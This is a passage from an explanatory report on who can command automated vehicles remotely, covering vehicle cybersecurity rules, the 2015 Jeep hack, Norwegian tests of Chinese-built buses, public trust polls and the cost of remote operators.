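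Manufacturers and dealers can sometimes disable a machine remotely too. CNN reported in 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and that it reached Chechnya, where its new holders found that someone had locked it remotely. Whoever can lock a stolen combine harvester can probably also lock one that is still with its owner, and the farmer who paid for it may not know who has that power.

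Police officers and road crews have legal authority over traffic, which they mostly exercise with hand signals, signs and lights. To have a remote command sent to a vehicle, they usually have to ask a company. General Motors' OnStar service has been able to slow stolen cars for the police since 2009. The owner reports the theft, an officer confirms that the car is in sight, and OnStar gradually reduces the engine's power while the steering and brakes keep working. Since July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has similarly let emergency officials send the manufacturer of a driverless fleet a message marking out an area, and the manufacturer must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

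If the police have to go through the company, fewer people can command a vehicle directly, and the company can check that a request is genuine. But the police then depend on the company's staff to respond, and those staff may also be dealing with a power cut that has stranded half the fleet.

| Party | What it may do | How | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or keeper | Start the vehicle, choose the trip, switch it off | Controls in the vehicle, phone app | Software that refuses to drive outside its operating conditions |
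| Fleet operator | Assign trips, withdraw vehicles, advise or approve manoeuvres | Data link | The vehicle's own safety checks |
| Manufacturer | Change the software, disable a feature | Update over the mobile network | An approval authority, if the change affects approved functions |
| Police and road crews | Direct traffic, close roads, order a vehicle to stop or move | Signals and signs, a request to the company, sometimes driving | A vehicle that fails to recognise them, or a company that does not respond |
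| Regulator | Restrict or ban a fleet | Order to the company | The courts |

### How a car should respond to a police officer

The UN rules on automated driving call police officers and others who direct traffic "road safety agents". A separate guidance document is meant to explain how a driving system should handle their instructions, and governments disagreed about it in 2026.

Britain proposed wording in the spring, and GlobalAutoRegs summarises it. Its examples of instructions include pulling over, giving way, moving out of the way, avoiding a particular road and stopping after a collision. An agent might convey them with lights, a siren, a loudspeaker or a written sign. The system must have a strategy for detecting and responding to them, but the driving software need not provide the response. A car with a fallback user could hand control to that person. The manufacturer could also rely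 on remote staff or let the officer drive, as Waymo did on Interstate 280.

A competing proposal in the UNECE working group would have made the driving system responsible for responding to instructions as well as detecting them. It would also have deleted the examples of remote intervention, because the group had left that subject for its next phase of work. A later text, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, moved back towards the British approach. Under that text, switching the system off would count as an appropriate response if it allows another way of complying.

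Britain's approach is realistic about what software can do, since Waymo had to change how its cars handle junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. But it lets a manufacturer depend on remote staff, for whom the UN rules still set no standard. The competing version would avoid that dependence, but the software would have to understand every instruction an officer might give. Those instructions also vary between countries, according to another UNECE paper.

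The guidance is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in the United States, NHTSA plans a chapter on emergency responders in its own voluntary guidance.

A hand signal doesn't prove who is giving it, so anyone with a reflective jacket can wave a car to a halt. Human drivers can't verify the person's identity either, and mostly obey anyway. Society can tolerate this because an impostor has to stand in the road, affects only the nearest cars and risks arrest. A sensible design would let a car stop for almost anybody but require confirmation before it does something dangerous, such as driving the wrong way along a freeway.

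### Four defences

Remote commands need stronger protection than hand signals because the sender can be anywhere and can reach many vehicles at once. Protection usually starts with authentication, which establishes who sent a command. The sender's computer uses a secret key to attach a digital signature, and the vehicle checks it with a matching public key. If anyone alters the message, the check fails. The message also needs a time or a serial number so that the vehicle can reject a copy of an old command.

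Authentication cannot establish whether a command is a good idea. A Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus because an authorised agent answered "No" to its query, so requiring signed commands would not have prevented the error.

Limiting what remote commands can do helps protect against both mistakes and stolen passwords. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph, and Waymo's software can reject a path that a remote agent suggests. Commands to a whole fleet should have tighter limits than commands to one car. A company with 3,000 cars could require two people to approve an update and then send it to 30 cars first, giving engineers a chance to notice a faulty or malicious update before it reached more than 1% of the fleet.

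Logs record who sent each command and what the vehicle did next. They help investigators distinguish an agent's mistake from a software fault or an intrusion, although they do not prevent any of these. They could therefore protect an agent from being blamed for a command that somebody else sent, provided that an intruder cannot edit the record.

The last defence is a safe stop that works without the network. If a car halts wherever it is as soon as it loses its connection, anyone who can disrupt the network can stop every such car in the area, and so can an ordinary network failure. A car that can drive itself to a lay-by is much less exposed to either.

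### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Two UN regulations from 2020 turn much of this into law for road vehicles. Regulation No. 155 covers cybersecurity, and No. 156 covers software updates. The EU has required both for all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not belong to the agreement behind them, and NHTSA publishes only voluntary advice on vehicle cybersecurity.

Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, which an approval authority must certify at least every three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must assess the risks, including those from suppliers' parts, and show that its protective measures work. It must keep watching for attacks after the vehicles are sold and report to the authority at least once a year.

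Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer must protect updates from tampering and keep track of which software each approved vehicle runs. The vehicle must notify its user of an update, and if installation fails, it must go back to the earlier version or enter a safe state. An update that changes how the vehicle meets its approval requirements needs the authority's agreement first. This gives the authority some control over updates, the manufacturer's most far-reaching power, though an approved update can still contain a fault that nobody spotted in testing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party adopted amendments to both regulations in September 2026, partly on how to identify software.

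Meeting the cybersecurity rules can be expensive for older designs. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because it did not think updating the car's electronics to comply was worthwhile.

Both regulations mainly protect a link that the manufacturer controls from outsiders. They offer much less protection against the manufacturer itself, because it holds the keys and sends the updates.

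### Protecting machinery against corruption

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, contains a similar duty under the heading "protection against corruption", meaning corruption of software and data. Its central requirement, quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, is that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead "to a hazardous situation". For example, a driverless warehouse vehicle must not lurch forward when a technician connects a laptop to it.

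The regulation also requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not, and a log of interventions and new versions must remain available for five years after each upload. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by third parties. A supervisor who can stop and restart a machine from an office relies on this protection as much as on the camera picture.

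In 2025, four associations representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and materials-handling machinery asked the European Commission to delay the cybersecurity provisions until 11 December 2027. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, will apply in full from that date. They also asked for at least two more years for the independent assessment of machines with AI in safety functions. IBF Solutions reports that they dropped the AI request in a revised paper in early 2026, without giving a reason.

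Their main argument is that a company would have to comply with the machinery rules in January and then repeat much of the work for the Cyber Resilience Act in December. According to the revised paper, compliance costs more than €1 million for each platform architecture (the shared electronic design behind a range of machines), and some manufacturers face an extra €5 million. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) adds that experts are scarce and describes 70% of the costs as generic and unavoidable. If so, a delay would mostly postpone those costs, and the saving has to come from doing the work only once.

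ETUC opposed any delay. It argued that companies had known about the duty for years, and that those that had not prepared would not do so with more time. It also worried that buyers would struggle to tell protected machines from unprotected ones sold during the extension. *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting*, by the construction-equipment association CECE, records that a few member states and a consumer association also opposed the delay.

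The unions have the better case on safety. Eleven months is short, but a machine sold without protection in that time could stay in use for 20 years. The manufacturers are right that the technical standard they need is late. DIN's *Safety of machinery* describes the draft, which covers accidental and malicious corruption and includes interfaces to remote devices. The Commission heard at the April 2026 meeting of its machinery experts that publication was planned for October, three months before the duty applies. Manufacturers of some categories of machine will need an independent assessment if they cannot fully apply such a standard.

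The European Commission did not foresee a delay, according to its minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), but an industry representative suggested having a "Plan B".

Under the part of the Cyber Resilience Act that already applies, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and serious security incidents since 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). The Act doesn't cover cars because they have their own approval rules.

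### The Jeep recall of 2015

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving it on an American highway. They stopped the engine from driving the wheels, and in a separate low-speed test they disabled the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software, and the mobile network blocked the connection they had used.

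The demonstration showed that people with no right to command the car could affect its safety functions from far away. It did not show that criminals had done so, and Fiat Chrysler knew of no injuries. The recall covered 1.4 million cars, a figure based on which models had the same equipment rather than on tests of each car. That inference was sound, and the company was right to act on it without waiting for an accident. The case is more than a decade old and predates rules such as Regulation 155, so it is weak evidence of how secure a new car is.

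### The Norwegian bus tests of 2025

In 2025, Ruter tested a new Yutong electric bus and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that Yutong already has direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. This access extends to the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, and changing its software required a physical connection, according to ScandAsia.

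Ruter inferred from this access that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or make it unusable. Ruter's published account does not describe Yutong doing so, in the test or in service. The buses' cameras were not connected to the internet, so Ruter saw no risk that they could transmit pictures. Experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

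Yutong replied that remote control was technically impossible. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, not vehicle control. This seems to describe how Yutong uses its access, whereas Ruter was describing what the access might allow.

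The Danish transport agency Movia also played down the danger, telling Fortune (2025) that, according to advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway, neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. The advisers also said that the concern applied to any vehicle with such electronics, not just Chinese buses. Ruter agreed that nobody could drive its buses remotely, but that doesn't address its main concern, which is that a bus could be stopped remotely. Movia said that Danish authorities had not reported any bus being deactivated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese-Made Buses Can be Halted Remotely*.

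Ruter kept its Yutong buses and started to take control of their connection to the outside world. Each bus has only one connection between the outside world and its critical functions, so the bus is easy to isolate. Ruter is adding a way to delay incoming signals so that its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. It is also developing firewalls and setting stricter requirements for new buses. It expects the next generation of buses to be harder to secure, because manufacturers will integrate the systems more closely.

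### Keeping command in the country

The Norwegian tests led many people to ask which country the person in command belongs to. Under the state-security version of the principle, a foreign manufacturer should not be able to command vehicles on domestic roads, at least if a rival government could compel it to. Supporters point out that China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Thousands of vehicles stopping at once during a crisis could block a city.

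The United States has gone furthest in restricting Chinese and Russian suppliers. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 covers automated driving software and the equipment that connects a car to outside networks. From model year 2027, it bans the import and sale of cars that contain such software if the software comes from companies with sufficient ties to China or Russia. A similar ban on connection hardware starts with model year 2030. Also from model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese or Russian control need the department's authorisation to sell new connected cars in the country, even cars they build there. The rule applies only to passenger vehicles of up to about 4.5 tonnes, so it would not cover a Yutong city bus.

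A Chinese-built body can be acceptable if the command systems are American. Waymo's newest robotaxi uses a vehicle made by Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese group Geely. Waymo says the vehicle arrives without connectivity and that Waymo installs its own driving system in the United States.

The EU has no comparable ban. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would allow restrictions on high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors. The products the Commission has in mind include connected and automated vehicles. Parliament and the Council must agree on the revision before it can become law. Some national measures deal with a different risk. In February 2026 Poland's armed forces barred Chinese-made cars from military sites, mainly because of what the cars' sensors could record.

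Representative Carter extended the argument to people by objecting to Waymo's staff in the Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States. Proposed federal limits on where remote staff for driverless trucks and buses may work also extend it to people.

### The case against restrictions

Restrictions based on nationality are expensive for carmakers, which have to trace software and components through several layers of suppliers. Some asked the Commerce Department for more time. Polestar, a Swedish brand under Chinese control, warned in 2024 that the proposed rule would stop it from selling even the cars it built in South Carolina. Buyers also lose access to cheaper electric vehicles. Other governments can use the same reasoning, and China has restricted Teslas at military and government sites since 2021.

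The evidence of misuse is also weak, and there seems to be no public case of a carmaker stopping vehicles abroad on its government's orders. Defenders of the restrictions reply that a government would save this power for a serious crisis, so a clean record in peacetime proves little. This is reasonable, but no record could count against the argument, and it would justify excluding almost any foreign product with a data link. The argument is strongest where many vehicles depend on one supplier and the buyer cannot block the supplier's commands.

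Ruter's findings also suggest that nationality alone is a poor guide to risk. The Dutch bus was less exposed because it could not receive remote updates, and a newer Dutch bus might have had the same kind of link as the Yutong. Both manufacturers are foreign to Norway, and a rule allowing only domestic manufacturers to hold such access would have excluded nearly every bus on the market. Asking for control over the link was therefore more practical for Oslo. However, this approach requires Ruter to have staff who can judge an update, and the buses run without a security fix while staff inspect it.

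## Do people trust a vehicle more when a human is in command?

A passenger deciding whether to board one of Ruter's buses cannot inspect its data link or judge whether the staff who check the updates are competent. Trust is her willingness to rely on the bus even though she cannot verify that it is safe and could be harmed if it is not. Trustworthiness is whether the bus deserves that trust. A human in command can affect one without the other. For example, a uniformed steward may reassure passengers without being able to stop the bus, and a good remote team may make a taxi safer without passengers knowing that the team exists.

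*From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* points out that too little trust and too much can both do harm. People may reject a system that would serve them well, or rely on one that cannot cope. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches what the system can do. It varies with conditions, so a passenger might take a driverless taxi on a dry day but refuse one in a snowstorm that its software cannot handle.

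### What pollsters ask

Most Americans and Britons say they would rather not ride in a driverless car, however pollsters word the question.

| Country and date | Adults | What pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, August 2025 | 1,002 | Choice of taxi, at equal cost and convenience | 78% human driver, 9% driverless |
| Great Britain, October 2025 | 1,000 | The same | 85% human driver, 6% driverless |
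| United States, February 2026 | 5,119 | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 7% extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| United States, February–March 2026 | 8,567 | Comfort riding alone in an autonomous vehicle | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |
| United States, May 2026 | 1,112 | Wanting to ride in one, given the opportunity | 4% already had, 32% would, 55% would not |

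YouGov ran two polls in 2025. The first found Americans keen on having a human driver, and the second found Britons slightly keener. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports the February survey, which the Pew Research Center ran. The May figures come from YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), and *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) has the largest sample.

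None of these questions isolates human command. A taxi driver both operates the car and carries the bags, so someone who prefers a human driver may have either in mind. In the May poll, 49% named the lack of human assistance as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, but 34% named having no social interaction as an advantage, and 29% named the lower risk of harm from a human driver. The wording also leaves out remote staff. YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults about riding in a fully driverless car, which it described as "a vehicle with no human driver on board". That description covers both a car that nobody supervises and one that a remote operator can help, so respondents could have imagined either.

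Americans more clearly want command over deployment. In the May poll, 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, which is close to Muller's "if, when and how".

### Trust and the safety record

The EESC expected in 2018 that people would accept driverless cars once they were as safe as other transport. So far, opinion has not followed the safety record. In the May poll, 65% of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7% chose a driverless car. Waymo's injury figures strongly suggest that its cars are safer than human drivers on city streets. But the question was about driverless cars in general, and a respondent could reasonably doubt that other companies' cars are as safe as Waymo's.

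Opinion has barely moved in several years. *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), by the market research firm JD Power, puts Americans' confidence in automated vehicles at 39 out of 100, the same as in 2024 and two points higher than in 2023. According to the Miami Herald, Gallup found that the share of Americans who see driverless vehicles as the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in 2026. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports that the American Automobile Association (AAA) found in 2025 that 13% would trust a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier but below the 15% of 2022. The AAA survey had 888 respondents, so changes of that size may be mostly noise.

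The best evidence that people prefer a supervising human comes from the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). It uses an annual survey designed to represent the American population, and analyses the answers of licensed drivers who were at least somewhat familiar with vehicle automation. Over the six years, these drivers increasingly preferred level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise, and saw them as safer and trusted them more, while their comfort with fully automated robotaxis declined.

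The crash data for partial automation and for Waymo's taxis would suggest the opposite. Many of these drivers probably trust themselves more than the technology. In YouGov's May poll, 72% thought a car they drove themselves was safer than a driverless one, while 65% thought a car driven by the average driver was safer.

### People who have ridden in one

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one. In the Pew survey, 40% of them said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala, who also count people who are "somewhat" comfortable, found 72% compared with 21%.

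Some of this gap must have existed before the riders' first trip, because nervous people tend not to book a robotaxi. Riders also differ from non-riders in education and gender. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, compared with 3% of those with some college education or an associate degree, and men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden in one. Pew's comparison also rests on only about 250 riders, or 5% of its sample.

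Living near driverless taxis may have a smaller effect. InsideEVs reports a 2026 survey of more than 3,000 American consumers in which people in cities with Waymo seemed to be warming to robotaxis, while most people elsewhere remained sceptical. But MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 people surveyed in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, were sceptical about safety, and only 5% had recently used a robotaxi.

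Riding in an autonomous vehicle does not seem to reduce people's wish for control, even if they come to trust the software. Three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, and Batur and Pendyala found that people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle wanted this just as much as people who hadn't. But riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport as more reliable.

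### A steward on the bus

Nearly all shuttle trials have had a human aboard, so they offer little evidence of what a human presence adds. *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport* covers pilots in which every vehicle had to carry an operator for safety, regulatory and technical reasons. The researchers could only ask passengers whether they would ride without one, on a scale from "No, never" to "Yes definitely".

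Passengers say that the operator matters. On one electric automated minibus, 88% of the 115 passengers who answered agreed that they felt safe because a human operator was aboard. The statement combined two claims, that the passenger felt safe and that the operator was the reason, so a passenger who felt safe for some other reason had no good way to answer. In interviews, passengers said they were confident that the operator could take over quickly, and they had often seen the operator do so.

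*Taking the self-driving bus* reports a choice experiment that found the opposite effect. In it, 282 people in the Netherlands and Germany chose between hypothetical trips on self-driving and ordinary buses. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature of a trip added to its appeal, and found that having a steward on board made the self-driving bus less appealing. Respondents may have taken the steward as a sign that the bus was not ready, or disliked the idea of being watched. Because the trips were hypothetical, they also had no real bus to be nervous about.

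These findings are compatible if people want a steward on a vehicle that visibly needs one but would prefer a vehicle that doesn't need one. Some vehicles do need a steward. During tests of a shuttle for vulnerable passengers, malfunctions caused safety-critical problems, and operators learned to recognise the pattern and take over before an incident (*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024)). Passengers had good reason to trust that shuttle more because of its operator. The manufacturer refused to release its operating data, so nobody outside the company could calculate how often passengers depended on the operator.

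Passengers may value a steward partly for reasons unrelated to driving, such as protection from other passengers. Only 16% of Americans told Batur and Pendyala that they would be comfortable sharing an autonomous vehicle with strangers, while 25% would be comfortable riding alone. When researchers put a social robot on an automated bus, passengers felt more secure with a human operator and doubted that the robot would have any authority over an aggressive passenger. A remote assistant who cannot see into the cabin can't help with an aggressive passenger either. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a staff member on board.

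An American trial came closer to isolating the human's role by varying how much of the driving the automation did. Older adults rode a shuttle for 90 minutes on highways and gravel roads, and in one phase the automation did 95% of the driving. *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America* reports no significant difference in anxiety between the phases, though a few people became more anxious in the 95% phase when the shuttle merged onto the highway or crossed junctions. Participants trusted automated vehicles more after the ride than before. Because an operator could take over in every phase, the trial did not test the effect of having no human in command.

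Even less is known about whether these effects last. The older adults gave their answers after a single ride. A longer pilot, in 2020 and 2021, surveyed 922 people at the start and 608 at the end, and some of the questions were about using the shuttle without a steward. *How Testing Impacts Willingness to Use and Share Autonomous Shuttles with Strangers* (2024) found that people who trusted the shuttles and were optimistic about technology were more willing to use them. But this links one attitude to another, and does not show how trust would change if the steward left.

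Remote supervision has been studied even less. Kaszas and Roberts (2023), in *Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars*, noted that many researchers had studied attitudes to self-driving cars, but few had looked at comfort with or without supervision by a third party. A proper test would give passengers identical rides and vary only what they believe about the humans involved. The shuttle in *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform*, which simulates a driverless vehicle for research, could be used for this. Experimenters could tell a random half of the passengers that a remote supervisor was watching, and give some of them a stop button.

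### The stop button

A stop button gives a passenger some command of the vehicle. In 2020 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, recommended that driverless fleets give passengers a way to interrupt a trip in an emergency, partly to build public trust. WardsAuto describes two ways to do this. An emergency stop brings the vehicle to a controlled stop, after which the fleet's staff may restart it. An emergency call connects the passenger to those staff, who can reroute the vehicle or have it pull over.

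AVSC gave greater trust as a reason for the feature, not as an experimental finding. It also acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how much control passengers should have, since an unexpected stop can be dangerous in moving traffic. A controlled stop still meets the public's wish for manual control better than a steering wheel would, because some people take over slowly, but a stop button would not help passengers on a freeway in front of a grass fire.

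### Reassurance that misleads

Telling passengers that humans are watching could make them trust the vehicle too much. A Waymo passenger who believes that someone is following her journey is mistaken, since agents normally see a car only after it sends a request for help. The company would inform her better by saying that staff can answer requests from the car but don't watch the road for it.

A product's name can mislead drivers, which is dangerous because they are supposed to be the safeguard. An AAA survey found that 22% of Americans expected driver support systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car without any supervision (Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*). The survey did not compare these names with plainer ones, so this figure alone does not show that the names caused the belief.

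In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five level 2 systems, giving the systems' names but not the carmakers'. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, against 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Many people already knew Autopilot from the news, so its reputation may explain some of the difference. The survey did not measure whether drivers who thought hands-free driving was safe actually tried it.

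In November 2026 Tesla renamed its Full Self-Driving system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, calls this a calculated move to win the votes Tesla needs for EU-wide approval. Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, had called the old name "misleading", and his ministry argued that the system does not take over the full driving task.

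The new name is more accurate and may help a first-time buyer understand the driver's job. It will probably help less with someone who has owned the car for years and watched it handle thousands of junctions. Bainbridge's argument about monitoring still applies to a driver who knows what the system is called. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes beyond individual names by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself.

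### Did the Philippines disclosure lower trust?

Waymo had described its remote assistants publicly in 2024, but many people first heard of them in February 2026, when the company told the Senate that some of them work in the Philippines. The headline of Sims's (2026) TechSpot article, *Waymo Admits That Its Autopilot Is Often Just Guys from the Philippines*, presented the automation as a pretence. The Verge's *No, remote operators in the Philippines are not ‘controlling’ Waymo robotaxis* (2026) replied to many similar posts by pointing out that Waymo's safety chief had told senators the staff do not drive the cars.

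Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argued more carefully that Waymo had avoided saying whether its assistants legally count as drivers, and that its cars could arguably drop to level 2 for some tens of seconds while they ask for help. The level 2 classification is doubtful, because a level 2 car needs constant supervision and a Waymo can reject the advice it gets. But his criticism of the company's vagueness was fair. CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026) described a debate in Washington about how autonomous the taxis are.

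Headlines and posts show only that some people felt deceived. The little survey evidence available does not suggest a large drop in public trust. JD Power surveyed 2,898 American vehicle owners in April 2026, two months after the hearing, and its index was the same as in 2024. That is a weak test, because a drop in February could have cancelled out an earlier rise, and the index combines seven measures that can move in different directions. Nobody seems to have surveyed the same people before and after the disclosure, or told half of a sample about the remote staff and compared the two halves' answers.

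In the polls, many Americans count the absence of human help as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, which suggests that people don't object to the help itself. They are more likely to object to learning about it late, from a senator's question.

### What would justify trust

A good average safety record may not persuade people to trust automated vehicles. The UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) warned that the public will not trust them if it blames crashes on faceless technology companies or lax regulation. It added that if people come to see these vehicles as they see trains and aircraft, they could expect them to be 100 times safer than human-driven cars. By comparison, Waymo's 92% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians is roughly a twelvefold improvement.

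Companies can at least give people good grounds for trust, starting by explaining who does what. A notice in the car could state whether remote staff can see or hear passengers, whether they can stop the car, and who will come if it gets stuck. The British paper also recommended labels on the outside of automated vehicles. Labels might have a drawback, though, because about one in five Americans told Batur and Pendyala that they would step out in front of a self-driving car more readily than in front of one with a human driver.

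Outsiders also need data to check the companies' claims. The same paper recommended that manufacturers publish a summary of the safety case and that regulators review a trial again whenever it removes its safety driver. Incident reports would be more useful if they gave the distance driven and covered blocked ambulances, closed lanes and wrong answers from remote staff. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked with JD Power on its study, called for "transparent performance data, governance guardrails and clear accountability". Robotaxi users seem to agree with him about oversight. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found through interviews that regulation and institutional oversight shaped users' trust, along with their own rides and the vehicle's safety features.

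A stop control deserves trust only if it works when someone needs it. Inspectors could press the button at freeway speed, in heavy traffic and with the network down, then publish how long the car took to stop and where. They could run the same test on the remote operator's controls.

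## How many people does human command take, and what does it cost?

A remote operator's controls are useful only if an operator is free to use them, and companies pay operators by the hour. Automation saves money in transport mainly by reducing the paid human time needed for each hour a vehicle runs. Any human command adds some of that time back, whether it comes from a steward on a bus or an agent responding to a robotaxi's request for guidance. The amount depends on the number of vehicles per operator.

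### What a driver costs

Drivers account for a little under half the cost of running a truck in the United States or a bus in Britain. In its annual figures, the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2026), the trucking industry's research body, put the average cost of running a truck in 2025 at $2.336 per mile, the highest it has recorded. Driver wages made up $0.818 of this and benefits $0.210, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026). Together these are 44% of the total. Truckload carriers had operating margins below 1%, so even a small cut in driver costs would matter a great deal.

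The Confederation of Passenger Transport (CPT), which represents British bus companies, collected costs from 62 operators. CPT's *Bus Industry Costs in June 2025* (2026) puts drivers' wages at 39.2% of costs outside London, or 45.5% with pensions, national insurance and other employment costs. CPT (2026) reports that by February 2026 a bus cost £60.45 an hour to run, of which about £27 was for the driver if the driver's share had not changed. Halford's *NI hike cited as CPT Cost Monitor shows 4.1% rise* (2026) reports that labour as a whole made up 57.8% of costs in that survey. The rest of the labour cost pays for mechanics, managers and office staff, most of whom a driverless bus would still need.

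The driver's share of costs is harder to estimate for taxis, and there seems to be no equally recent survey. Many taxi drivers work for themselves and earn whatever is left of the fare after paying for the car, the fuel and any commission. Their share is probably higher than a bus driver's, because a car costs much less to buy and run but still needs one driver.

### How many vehicles one operator serves

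Waymo reported having about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The number of active vehicles per agent was lower, because the fleet figure includes cars that were charging or parked. The fleet had grown to 3,500 by June, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). With the same 70 agents, the ratio would be 50 vehicles per agent, but Waymo does not seem to have published a newer staff count.

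The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates a much lower ratio of six robotaxis per remote operations staff member now, rising to 26 by 2035 (Wong, *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*). Part of the gap may arise because one figure counts agents on duty and the other counts everyone employed. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, so 70 agents on duty means roughly 300 on the payroll, or about ten vehicles per employee.

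The jobs also differ. At Baidu's Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, a remote driver in Wuhan steers, brakes and accelerates with vehicle-like controls when a car needs help, according to an account published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology. The driver cannot help another car until she has finished driving the first.

China's cap of three fully automated taxis per remote safety officer is the clearest official limit. It comes from the Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which let local authorities set stricter requirements. A commentary on the website Human Progress says the requirement has since loosened, and attributes the original ratio to worries about taxi drivers' jobs as well as traffic safety.

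Neither the German law on technical supervisors nor the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles sets how many vehicles one person may supervise, and European operators do not seem to have published figures comparable to Waymo's. Some US states require a remote operator to be available when a company tests a vehicle with nobody aboard, but *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found no jurisdiction anywhere that required one operator per vehicle. The limits proposed in Washington, DC, and in the federal bill on driverless trucks and buses are not yet law.

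### What sharing an operator saves

Suppose that an operator costs $30 an hour. This is an illustrative wage, not what any company pays.

| Vehicles per operator | Where the ratio comes from | Human time per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A driver, or a safety driver in the car | $30.00 |
| 3 | Chinese guidelines of 2023 | $10.00 |
| 6 | Goldman Sachs, current estimate | $5.00 |
| 26 | Goldman Sachs, forecast for 2035 | $1.15 |
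| 43 | Waymo, February 2026 | $0.70 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few vehicles added per operator. Going from one vehicle per operator to three saves $20 per vehicle-hour, and going from three to 43 saves another $9.30. Doubling the ratio to 86 would save only 35 cents more.

The cost per ride can be calculated without knowing how many cars are in service. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock for a week takes 11,760 hours of work. Over the same week, Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles, or about 34 rides and 340 miles for each hour an agent worked. At $30 an hour, the agents cost 88 cents a ride, or 9 cents a mile, compared with $1.03 a mile for an American truck driver. The Waymo figures leave out the people who talk to passengers, clean the cars and collect them when they break down.

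The conflict between human command and cost is therefore severe for a company that needs one person for every one or three vehicles, and much milder for a company that has one for every 43. Waymo could double its remote staff for less than a dollar a ride. The need for more staff depends on how long its cars wait for an answer.

### How long a car waits

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how many agents a fleet needs. If 3,000 vehicles are in service, each sends one request for help an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute, then 50 requests arrive every minute and keep an average of 50 agents busy. The request rate and handling time are invented for this example because Waymo keeps its real figures confidential.

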